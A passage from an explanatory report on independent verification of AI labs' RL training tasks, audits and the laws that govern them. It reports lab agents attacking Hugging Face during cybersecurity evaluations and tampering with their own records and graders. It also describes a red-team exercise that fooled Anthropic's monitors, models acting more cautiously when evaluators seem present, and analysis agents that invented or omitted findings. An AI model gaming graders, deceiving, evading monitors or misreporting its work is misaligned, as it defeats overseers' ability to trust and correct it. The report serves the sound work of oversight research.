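In its report, OpenAI attributes the attack to the agents' attempts to complete cybersecurity evaluations, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). This explanation is consistent with the outsiders' but less specific. The outsiders did not see OpenAI's report before publication and had agreed not to assess its claims, so they neither confirmed nor disputed them. The similarity between the two reports isn't independent confirmation either, because OpenAI's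 *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* says the outsiders' work informed OpenAI's analysis.

OpenAI's report covers more than the outsiders' work, including warning signs weeks earlier and what happened after the attack. The outsiders had agreed to answer seven questions, almost entirely about events from 7 to 13 July. The questions did not cover OpenAI's safeguards, whether similar incidents had happened before, or how training had produced the behaviour. Of these topics, the role of training matters most to anyone checking training environments, and OpenAI investigated it without the outsiders.

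One commenter on the LessWrong version of the report, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning*, called the team far too small and the scope far too narrow. Another argued that no other industry would call the report independent, since OpenAI could redact any non-public information. METR says that OpenAI made no redactions important to its conclusions except those noted in the report. It also admits that, in some decisions about wording and redactions, it considered the risk of discouraging companies from inviting investigators in future. Even so, three people with six days on site explained the agents' motives better than anything previously public, and they identified faults in the evaluation that a lab could fix.

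### A few dozen organisations

Freedman told NPR that the field has a few dozen organisations worldwide, and much of the most sensitive work goes to a few of them. OpenAI, Anthropic and AISI all asked METR to review their incidents in the summer of 2026. METR also evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol before its release in June and, as METR's list of publications shows, Claude Opus 5.5 in September. If METR's methods have a blind spot, it will affect all of these reviews.

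Funding for outside verifiers is growing quickly from a low base. METR has $71 million in new commitments, almost nine times its 2025 budget, which Impala's third-party profile, *Model Evaluation and Threat Research Inc*, puts at about $8.2 million. Epoch AI's *Funders* lists a grant of $22.7 million in October 2026. But Anthropic spends $71 million on computing in about 16 hours, at the rate Josh You estimates for the third quarter.

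That comparison overstates the problem, because a verifier doesn't have to train a frontier model. For training tasks, the number of people matters more. If a lab spent $1 billion a year on environments, the most that Anthropic reportedly discussed, and paid $1,000 per task, it would have a million tasks. Reviewing each for three hours, as Terminal-Bench did, would take about 1,500 people a year. If the lab spent $30 million, the reviews would take 45 people.

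No outside organisation is likely to review every task for every lab. But reviewing a random sample of 300 tasks takes only 900 hours, so nine full-time people could do it four times a year at five labs. Outsiders are too few to replace the labs' own inspections, but there may be enough to test whether those inspections work.

The nine people would still need the right skills, which is harder to arrange. A sample of tasks might cover accounting, medicine and contract law as well as programming. Krywko's *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* quotes Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited around 30 AI companies. Chiodo thinks an audit team needs a counterpart for every role on the development team, and that work without a counterpart can't be audited. Part-time specialists could fill some of the gaps in checking such a sample, as they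 do when vendors build the tasks.

SecureBio's short deadline was not unusual. Dave Kasten of Palisade Research, which studies what AI systems can do, told NPR that labs often give outside evaluators 10 to 14 days' notice to test a model before release. More staff would help only partly, because new people need time to learn how a lab's systems work.

### Access comes before skill, and skill before access

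According to Meinke, outsiders need access to develop a method of looking for scheming, but they need a proven method to get access. The same problem affects other kinds of verification. The private tasks, rollouts and training records are inside the labs, so verifiers have to learn much of the work there.

The investigation at OpenAI shows how much outsiders learn on the job. The team kept seeing the term "PHASEONE" in the agents' messages and at first thought it was a stage in a project. On their third visit, they learned that it was an agent's name. If they had left after the planned two days, they would have missed this and published a less complete report.

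Former lab employees have some of the experience that verifiers need, but hiring them creates other difficulties. Robin Bloomfield, who founded the British consultancy Adelard and has worked on nuclear safety, told NPR that people with enough expertise will probably have had contact with those they assess.

METR has built up access gradually. For its Frontier Risk Report, it used the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) describes how a METR researcher also spent weeks inside Anthropic, acting in place of a misbehaving model to test the company's monitoring. The researcher disabled or fooled the monitors with modest effort, though the monitors would have caught the plan almost immediately if they had also read the researcher's notes. The exercise revealed a weakness to Anthropic and gave METR experience it couldn't have got from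 public models.

Even an established verifier can have security problems. METR disclosed that earlier in 2026 attackers had stolen a key it used for public models and later probed its publicly accessible systems. METR believes the attackers reached no sensitive information, but a lab could reasonably ask a smaller organisation for stronger proof of security.

Freedman and Hadfield argue that legally required verification would draw engineers and auditors into the field, so expertise would no longer be mainly inside the labs. They also say that technical talent isn't what's missing, since organisations such as METR, Apollo Research and SecureBio already have much of it. Demand would probably attract people, as METR's recent hiring suggests, but training them would take time. A law that took effect before they were trained could force labs to buy certificates from whoever was available.

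In Fathom's *Who Evaluates the Evaluators?*, Shea Brown, who runs the assurance firm BABL AI, says that clients can't really tell which assurance firms are able to do the work. They see impressive LinkedIn profiles but don't learn whether those people have ever done an evaluation. If he is right, verification has the same lemons problem as the market for tasks. Fathom campaigns for licensed verifiers, so it has an interest in describing the present market as disordered, but Brown is criticising his own trade.

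Verifiers could gain and demonstrate some skill without entering a lab. Gabor and Rajan worked on public benchmarks, and a lab could give applicants old tasks with known faults and count how many of the faults they find. These methods would work well for checking graders but would do less to prepare someone to judge the decisions made during a training run, which is what Apollo Research wants to do.

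### No agreed test for a good environment

No accepted standard defines when an environment or a task is good enough. Suppose two verifiers examine the rent task. One approves it because the engineers' repair passes, and the other rejects it because the every-fourth-year rule passes too. Both could honestly say they verified it.

Brown told Fathom that no firm standard defines sufficient testing. Rumman Chowdhury, who runs the evaluation company Humane Intelligence, says that every time, she has to work out with the client what "good" means. This can produce a careful evaluation, but nobody can compare its result with another firm's.

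Several organisations are working on parts of the problem. The AI Evaluator Forum, an industry group, produced AEF-1, a voluntary standard that sets minimum operating conditions and asks evaluators to disclose details such as how much time they had and their conflicts of interest. A reader could learn from such a disclosure how rushed SecureBio was, but not whether its test questions were sound. The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI) has a director of standards, and its founder co-wrote the four assurance levels, but those levels grade audits of a whole company. Fathom also describes the AI Risk Management Framework from NIST, the US standards agency, as important work, but calls the science of measurement young.

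A standard for training tasks would be hard to write as a single limit on errors, because the same grader could meet the limit for one model and fail it for another. Suppose the standard allowed at most 5% of rewarded attempts to be false passes. If a model truly solves a task in 70% of attempts, the grader could wrongly accept up to 3.7% of all attempts. If the model solves it in 2% of attempts, the grader could wrongly accept only about 0.1%. A workable standard might instead specify the checks, such as how many wrong solutions the verifier must try and how strong the model writing them must be.

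It could also specify how to prove that an environment is isolated, which is simpler. But written guidance isn't enough unless people apply it. AISI's guidelines already recommended matching the isolation to each evaluation's design.

Evaluators are more doubtful about tests of how a model will behave. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research told NPR that it is very difficult to draw conclusions from test results about settings other than the ones tested. Anka Reuel, who studies evaluation at Stanford, said that evaluations are becoming less accurate as systems become more complex. Mallen still thinks there is fairly strong evidence that current models don't game their tasks to pursue very long-term goals.

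Models may also treat evaluators differently from other people. Krywko reports that in August, researchers at Transluce gave models the same tasks while changing who appeared to be asking. The effects were small on average, but the models tended to reason at greater length and answer more cautiously when the person appeared to be a lab employee. Older models sometimes mentioned in their reasoning that they had recognised the person, but newer ones don't. Jacob Steinhardt, who leads Transluce, said the field doesn't really know how to solve this.

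Checking a task avoids most of these problems. If the rent program's tests accept a wrong repair, they will accept it no matter who submits it. Outside verifiers can therefore certify graders more reliably than they can certify that a model is safe.

### Letting AI do the checking

Automation is the obvious way to make up for the shortage of people, and it is already cheap for simple checks. Rajan's attack on 49 coding tasks cost about 12 cents per task. Reading long rollouts costs much more. METR and Redwood used about $400,000 of computing that OpenAI provided free, or roughly $300 per transcript. Many of those transcripts ran to millions of tokens, though, and ordinary training rollouts are usually far shorter.

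The investigators relied heavily on agents running GPT-5.6 Sol to read the material. METR acknowledges that one agent left out a large amount of data when preparing a figure, and another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. Both errors went unnoticed for some time. The agents produced well over a thousand pages of analysis, which the three investigators couldn't check thoroughly.

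Small changes in the instructions also changed the measured rate. When a model searched the transcripts for agents interested in tampering with their own records, it found them in at least 20%. Earlier searches with looser criteria, which also counted some other ways of tampering with the grader, found about 50%. A verifier could report either number in good faith, so a published rate should include the exact definition used.

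The analysis may also have been too lenient toward the agents. In one summary, GPT-5.6 Sol failed to make clear that an agent's conduct was plainly malicious and deceptive. When the investigators asked another agent to review the case, it suggested that the summary might have been too harsh. GPT-5.6 Sol had also powered about 5% of the agents in the attack. METR says it saw no specific case of the model lying in its analysis but can't rule it out.

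Using a model from another company would reduce that risk. Running two different models would show where they disagree, but it wouldn't catch errors that both make. A verifier can settle many disputes about graders by running the code, which is how Rajan discovered that most of the automatically written tests were faulty. Running the code can't settle what an agent was trying to do, so people still have to read the reasoning. METR believes that a reasonable human researcher with enough time would have avoided most of the AI agents' mistakes, but that people alone could not have done a similar investigation in six days.

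## The institutions that could do the verifying

The three people who investigated OpenAI's agents did so at the company's invitation and on agreed terms. Under another arrangement, they might have seen and published more, or been refused access. *Outsider Oversight* (Raji, Xu and colleagues, 2022) surveyed audits in fields such as finance, pollution control and health care, and found that "third party" covers very different arrangements. For example, private firms check children's toys, while public agencies inspect nursing homes. The paper compares audit systems by who sets the scope, how independent the auditor is, what the auditor may see, what standards apply and what happens after the report. Outside checks on AI could take six forms, which differ in the same ways.

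### Hired auditors

The simplest arrangement is a contract in which a lab or vendor chooses a firm, agrees with it on what to examine, and pays it. This needs no new law and could cover training tasks immediately, because the client decides what to show the firm. But the client can also limit what the firm checks. For example, a firm hired to confirm only that the rent task's tests accept the engineers' repair could issue an accurate certificate even if the task also rewards hardcoded dates.

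Avani Desai runs Schellman, a firm that sells such assessments. In *Schellman CEO*, Desai (2026) warns that customers may mistake a narrow favourable report for approval of the whole system, and that a firm that helped design a company's safety controls might not judge them objectively. She welcomes a new product from two American organisations, AICPA and AIUC, that combines a standard examination of a company's controls with quarterly technical tests of its AI agents. Repeated tests would suit training tasks too, because the next model may fool a grader that today's model can't.

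A client that controls publication can also distort what the auditor found. Raji and colleagues cite the disputed reporting of an audit that HireVue, a hiring software company, had commissioned from a consultancy.

### Embedded evaluators

On 12 September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to letting outside evaluators work inside it, in an essay called *We Must Pace the Frontier*. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged to match this, according to the news agency ANI. Both companies have since made agreements with METR and others.

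Of the six forms, this one has come closest to covering training tasks, since OpenAI has agreed to show some of these evaluators checkpoints and rollouts from its training. Because embedded evaluators work on site, they can also investigate a suspicious pass in a rollout in ways that an auditor working only from documents can't. They can open the task, talk to the person who wrote the grader and ask whether the lab filtered out the attempt before training.

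The weakness is that the lab picks the evaluators and decides what to do about their findings. No law requires either company to continue. OpenAI's first engagements last only weeks or months, so a lab that disliked a report could let the contract run out and invite someone else without breaking its pledge.

### ARC Prize and its two scores

An independent test operator writes its own tests, runs models on them and publishes the scores. ARC Prize, a nonprofit foundation, does this with ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar, game-like environments that people can solve in full. The lab that built the model doesn't run the official test and can't choose which result the public sees.

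*OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, which ARC Prize published on 3 September 2026, reports that the model scored 62.7% with one harness and 99.9% with another. A harness is the software that shows the model the state of the environment, passes its actions back and manages what it can still see of earlier steps. The lower score came from ARC Prize's standard harness, which treats every company's models alike. The higher score came from a harness that uses features OpenAI designed to manage its model's context, meaning the text the model can see at any one time. A long attempt can outgrow the context, and a model that loses its notes on how an environment works has to work it out again. This loss of notes probably explains much of the gap, though the two scores alone can't prove it.

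Both scores can be right. Someone comparing models from different companies needs the 62.7%, which ARC Prize treats as the like-for-like figure, while a customer who will use OpenAI's own tools may care more about the 99.9%. OpenAI has argued that evaluators should test a model together with its harness, in guidance that Fathom compares to crash-testing the whole car and not just the engine. OpenAI announced that Astra "saturates" the test, and if OpenAI alone had run it, readers might have seen only the higher score. The operator published both scores and explained the difference.

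An operator of this kind sees how a model performs but not what the lab trained it on. A low score might make someone suspect faulty training tasks, but it couldn't show which ones.

### A shared body for private evaluations

Labs also have private evaluations, which they usually run only on their own models, so nobody can compare the results across companies. Even scores on a public benchmark can be hard to compare when each lab runs it differently. OpenAI has reported scores on 477 of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified, while Anthropic has usually used all 500. A model that solves 382 of the 477 scores 80.1%. On the full set it could score between 76.4% and 81%, depending on how it did on the other 23.

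A shared body could hold each lab's private tests, run them the same way on every member's models, and publish the scores but not the tests. Epoch AI's held-out FrontierMath problems were a small step in this direction. If labs, governments and donors funded the body together, no single lab could threaten its budget.

Such a body might also find more false passes, because each lab would have a reason to report faults that raise its competitors' scores. The lab that owns a test would still have one advantage, since it could have trained its model on similar tasks. Members would probably share only their evaluations, because their training tasks reveal more about their next model.

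### Licensed verifiers

Under the independent verification organisation (IVO) model, a government sets the outcomes that AI systems must meet and licenses private bodies to check them. *Independent Oversight Marketplace for AI*, an unsigned handout on the website of Minnesota's House of Representatives, describes how an IVO turns those outcomes into technical criteria and tests models whose makers volunteer. A model that passes gets a seal of approval, and a state could add some protection from lawsuits. The model loses its seal if it stops meeting the criteria. The government revokes an IVO's licence if the IVO is no longer independent of the industry.

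Fathom, the leading advocate of the IVO model, would make verification compulsory for catastrophic risks and keep it voluntary for ordinary harm to people and property. It also wants IVOs to test AI models directly, with their own methods, instead of checking that a company did what its documents promise. That approach suits training tasks well, because an IVO that merely confirmed that a lab had reviewed the rent task would miss the every-fourth-year rule if the lab's reviewer had missed it.

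The proposals of summer 2026 differed most over what should happen when a model failed. A draft bill in Congress, the Great American AI Act, would have had IVOs report dangerous models to attorneys general, who could ask a court to step in. Anthropic wanted the government to be able to block such a model. OpenAI wanted the government to have only an advisory role. Fathom read OpenAI's proposal as letting each lab hire its own auditor.

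LawAI's objection that certifiers who need the labs' business may become lenient applies to most versions. The Minnesota handout also proposes that states recognise each other's outcomes and standards, much as they recognise driving licences. If a certificate from one state counted everywhere, there would be a further risk that labs would go to whichever state had the easiest standards.

### Government institutes

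A government body doesn't need the labs' money and could have a legal power to demand access, but in the United States the government has mostly had to ask for it. In June 2026 President Trump signed an executive order for the federal government to vet the most advanced systems for up to a month before release, but Newsday (2026) reports that participation is voluntary and that the vetting concerns national security risks. The framework for these reviews was still confidential on 9 September, when ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) urged the president to publish it, so the public couldn't tell what passing a review meant.

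Independence from the labs doesn't guarantee good tests. Raji and colleagues describe how NIST regularly tested face recognition software for years without measuring how its errors differed between groups. NIST began measuring this only after outside researchers published an audit, and it then found that some groups were up to 100 times more likely than white men to be misidentified. Raji and colleagues add that the agency that approves AI medical devices has largely relied on the makers' own benchmarks.

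Government inspectors are also scarce. According to the same survey, public inspections in other industries often start from a complaint or a sign of risk because the agency can't visit everyone. People outside the lab and vendor usually aren't in a position to complain about training tasks.

The six forms compare as follows.

| Form | Who appoints the verifier | Who pays | What it sees | What it publishes | What follows a failure | Does it reach training tasks? |
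|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hired auditor | Lab or vendor | Lab or vendor | Whatever the contract allows | What the client permits, unless a law requires more | The client decides | Yes, if the client wants |
| Embedded evaluators | Lab | Lab, or the evaluator's donors | Internal models and selected training records | Findings, subject to redactions | The lab decides | Partly |
| Independent test operator | Appoints itself | Its own funders | The model's performance on the operator's tests | Scores and methods | A low public score | No |
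| Shared body | Its members | Labs, governments and donors together | Members' private tests and models | Scores but not tests | A low public score, or a corrected test | Only if members submit them |
| Licensed IVO | Usually the lab, from a government list | Usually the lab | Whatever the law or contract provides | A certificate or report | Loss of the certificate, or court action | It could, but none is yet required to |
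| Government institute | Government | Taxpayers | What labs volunteer or a law compels | What the government chooses | Advice, or a ban if the law allows one | Only with the lab's consent or a legal power |

### Where the law stands

State lawmakers have moved faster than Congress, but their laws mostly concern checks on safety policies. Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits* (an advocacy group's account, from October 2026) lists new laws in Illinois, California and Virginia, though Virginia has so far ordered only a study of how to license independent verification organisations (IVOs). Fathom reports that Connecticut authorised a voluntary pilot in May. The main laws and agreements at the end of 2026 are as follows.

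| Measure | Status | Outside check it requires | RL tasks and datasets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 315 | Signed; audits start in 2028 | Yearly audit of the largest labs | Covered only if the lab's own safety framework includes them |
| California SB 813 | Signed; criteria for IVOs due by 2028 | None | Not covered |
| California AB 1405 | Signed; registry due by 2029 | None, but it regulates auditors | Not covered |
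| New York RAISE Act | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 | None | No outside check |
| EU code of practice | Voluntary | Outside tests of the riskiest models, with exceptions | Not covered |
| Federal FRONTIER Act | In House committee in September 2026; not law | Audits for large labs, IVOs for the largest | No specific duty in the published summaries |
| White House accord | Signed in September 2026; voluntary | Outside assessment of safety controls | No specific duty |

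### Illinois SB 315

Illinois was the third state to regulate large AI developers, after California and New York, and the first to make them hire an outside auditor (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*). The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires a lab that trains a frontier model and had revenue above $500 million in the previous year to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks. From 2028, the lab must also hire a third party every year to audit whether it has complied with these duties, which include following its own framework.

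The Act's definition of a frontier model counts the computing used for reinforcement learning towards the threshold of 10^26 operations. The audit section does not mention training tasks, graders or datasets, but an audit could still cover them through promises in a lab's own framework. If a framework promised that someone would attack a sample of the lab's graders before each training run, the auditor would have to check whether that happened. A framework that left graders out would give the auditor no such promise to check. This follows from the wording, but nobody has yet tested it in an audit or a court.

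The framework concerns risks such as a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes over $1 billion in damage. A task that teaches a model to escape its developer's control might be relevant to those risks, but a false pass that raises a published score by a point would not be.

The audit duty doesn't apply to vendors. Mercor's revenue passed the law's yearly threshold within the first half of 2026, but a company has to train a frontier model to count as a frontier developer, and selling data and tasks isn't enough.

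The terms for auditors are stronger than the accord's. Neither side may have a financial interest in the other, and the lab can't make payment depend on the result. The auditor must have access to everything reasonably necessary for the audit, although the lab can ban note-taking and require the auditor to work on its premises. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the lab must publish a summary and a redacted copy, with reasons for the redactions. But the lab picks and pays its auditor, and the terms don't include random assignment or repeat checks by someone else.

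Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) puts the maximum penalty at $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Josh You estimates that Anthropic spends $3 million on computing in about 40 minutes. The published report may therefore matter more than the fine.

### California SB 813 and AB 1405

California will recognise IVOs without requiring anyone to use them. The law, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), gives a state agency until 1 January 2028 to set criteria for designating IVOs. The agency must consider whether an applicant can assess the risks of an AI system or model "in operation", which describes a model in use rather than the tasks used to train it. An IVO may accept market-rate payment from the company it assesses, provided the payment doesn't depend on the result.

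The governor signed a much weaker version of California's SB 813 than the original proposal. California Senate Rules Committee's *SB 813* (2026) names Fathom as the bill's source. Under an earlier version, a developer sued because its certified model hurt someone would have been presumed to have taken reasonable care, according to CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026). Under the final law, an audit is relevant evidence but does not settle the case. A certificate from a careless verifier therefore can't shield a lab as easily, but labs also have much less reason to volunteer for certification.

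From 2029, the companion law, AB 1405, requires auditors to register before offering or conducting a "covered" audit, and those who break the rules can lose their registration. SB 813 defines a covered audit as a check of controls that a company needs to comply with state law. Under that definition, someone like Jonathan Gabor could keep auditing benchmarks without registering, and so could a firm that checks training tasks for a vendor.

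Lawmakers also relaxed AB 1405's rule on auditors taking jobs with the companies they audit. According to CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), an earlier version barred auditors from taking such a job for 12 months after the audit. The final version bars them from seeking or accepting one only while they are taking part in the audit. An auditor who hopes to join a lab soon after auditing it may hesitate to write a harsh report.

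### New York and the European Union

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* (2026). Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) groups the amended act with California's transparency law and parts of the EU's AI Act, which generally require developers to assess their own risks and disclose what they find. New York has no equivalent of the Illinois audit, as Latham & Watkins notes, so the act gives outsiders no right to inspect RL tasks.

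The EU's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) goes further, but signing it is voluntary. Companies that sign its safety chapter agree to have qualified outside evaluators test their riskiest models, as well as testing the models themselves. They can skip the outside tests if a model is similar to one already shown to be safe enough, or if they have looked for qualified evaluators and failed to appoint any. The second exception could matter a good deal while evaluators are so scarce. The code doesn't require anyone to certify the tasks used to train the models.

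### The FRONTIER Act

Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, with four colleagues, introduced the FRONTIER Act on 23 July 2026. The bill grew out of their work on the Great American AI Act, according to *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, 2026). *US HB9925* (LegiScan, 2026) listed it as pending in a House committee in September. The bill will lapse when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027 unless both chambers pass it first.

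The stated purpose of the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) is federal oversight of the development and deployment of frontier AI. "Development" could include training, but neither the sponsors' summary, as reported in Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026), nor the fuller account in *National AI Rules Should Not Become a Privilege for Incumbents*, from the opinion newsletter amuse on X, mentions a duty to check RL tasks or datasets.

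According to the newsletter, the bill would create two outside checks. Large developers would need a yearly audit of whether they had followed their own safety framework, much as in Illinois. Companies with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI development spending over three years would also need a licensed IVO. The IVO would judge whether the framework would keep catastrophic risk acceptably low if the company followed it perfectly.

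The difference matters for training tasks. Suppose a framework requires only that every grader accept one known solution. A compliance audit would confirm that the lab had run this check on the rent task. An IVO could object that the check can't catch hardcoded answers, and that a model trained on thousands of such graders might learn to cheat in dangerous settings. The IVO would still have to connect the weak graders to a catastrophic risk, which would be difficult for most individual tasks.

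The newsletter warns that a shortage of licensed assessors could slow down new labs, though it acknowledges that the bill requires a yearly review of the market's capacity and independence. The strictest duties also apply only to companies that could probably tolerate a delay. Jim Germer (2026) makes a different criticism in *The accounting lesson Congress still hasn't applied to AI*, arguing that oversight begins too late unless records are made as events happen. This is especially true of training, because a later checkpoint may no longer show what an earlier one did.

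CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models* (2026) reports that OpenAI supports the kind of independent assessment the bill proposes. Representative Josh Gottheimer wants a government agency to review the most advanced models and says third-party audits alone are not enough. The bill would also override some state laws, so it could replace Illinois's audits. Illinois has partly prepared for this, since its law lets a lab comply by meeting a designated federal standard if that standard includes equivalent independent audits.

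### The White House accord

Trump and six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026. It is voluntary and not legally enforceable, though Trump called it "morally binding", according to NDTV Profit. The companies agreed to monitor risks, set up internal controls and bring in outside auditors or evaluators to judge whether the controls work. A board committee at each company is to oversee the findings and the company's response.

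Desai calls the accord encouraging but objects that it doesn't specify who is qualified to assess a company, what makes an assessor independent or how to handle conflicts of interest. Two companies could therefore both keep the promise even if one commissioned a thorough investigation and the other a brief review by a friendly firm. She wants minimum qualifications, published methods, disclosure of commercial relationships and independent quality checks on the assessors.

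Schellman already sells accredited assessments, so these rules would benefit it by reducing competition from newcomers. That is a reason to be careful about her remedies, particularly accreditation, which could exclude a small research group that is good at finding broken graders. It doesn't weaken her criticism of the gap, because a reader who knows only that a company complied with the accord can't tell which kind of assessment it bought.

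The accord covers training tasks only if a company includes its review of them among the controls to be assessed. Desai describes no requirement to do so.

### When an audit is too narrow to help

The Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT), a digital rights nonprofit, supports outside assessment. But in *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026), it warns that a badly designed system could overlook the main causes of risk or the harms that most affect people, and end up protecting AI companies more than the public. As an example, it cites a 2021 New York City law that requires audits of AI hiring tools but appears to have been too narrow to change employers' behaviour much.

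Something similar could happen with training tasks. In 2028 an Illinois auditor could correctly report that a lab had followed its framework while a fifth of the lab's RL tasks rewarded cheating. The lab could then advertise that it had passed an independent audit, and few readers would check what the audit had left out.

A wider scope also creates difficulties. CDT's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) notes that it is still very hard to build evaluations that measure what assessors intend, and that people disagree about which risks matter most. Graders are easier to check than a model's safety, so an audit limited to graders could be more reliable than a broad one, as long as nobody mistook it for a broad one.

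### What a scheme for training tasks would need

No proposal described so far would set up regular checks of RL tasks. Any account of what such a scheme would need is therefore inference, though some of its parts exist elsewhere.

First, the companies that make tasks should have a duty to disclose information about them. A vendor could be required to supply a record of the wrong solutions it tried, the result of a blind solve, and the origin of the material. It would also have to let buyers show the task to a verifier, under a "flow-down" agreement like those Brundage and colleagues describe. If a buyer reported a defect, the vendor would have to tell every other buyer within a fixed time.

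The duty couldn't require a long human review of every task, because that could cost more than the cheapest tasks sell for. Vendors could instead run an automated attack like Rajan's on every task and have people review only a sample. The duty would also have to cover tasks that labs build themselves, or it would give labs another reason to bring the work in-house, where no customer checks it.

A law could require labs above a certain size to train only on tasks that come with these records, rather than regulate dozens of start-ups directly. Vendors that depend on a few large customers would soon provide the records.

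A verifier would also need the right to draw its own sample, including from tasks the lab had bought. The lab shouldn't be able to choose the verifier or end its access early. Germer's point about records also applies here. During training, the lab would have to log each task's fingerprint and how often it used the task, because it could alter a list compiled afterwards.

The verifier could publish an estimated defect rate instead of a pass or fail. If 30 of 300 randomly drawn tasks had defects, the true rate would probably be between 7% and 14%. An honest lab wouldn't fail because of one unlucky draw, and readers could follow the rate from year to year. A high rate could trigger a larger sample, and the lab could be required to withdraw the worst environments until it had repaired them.

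Finally, the industry would need a register of defects, so a lab that finds a broken task can warn the vendor's other customers. A neutral body could list the fingerprints of defective tasks, with the type of fault and the date. Each lab could download the whole list and compare it with its own tasks, without revealing which ones it had bought. If a vendor edited a task for each customer, the task's fingerprint would change, so tasks would also need an identifier that survives editing.

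The register shouldn't publish working exploits, because labs train models on public text and a model could learn the exploits from the register. The body could publish totals by type of defect and give the details only to companies that prove they hold the task. If several reports concerned the same vendor, the body could ask a verifier to inspect that vendor's other products. Public inspectors in other industries use complaints this way.

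A lab could start part of this without a new law by committing in its safety framework to have an outside verifier draw a random sample of its RL tasks every year and publish the defect rate. From 2028, the auditor that Illinois requires would then have to check whether the lab had kept that commitment.
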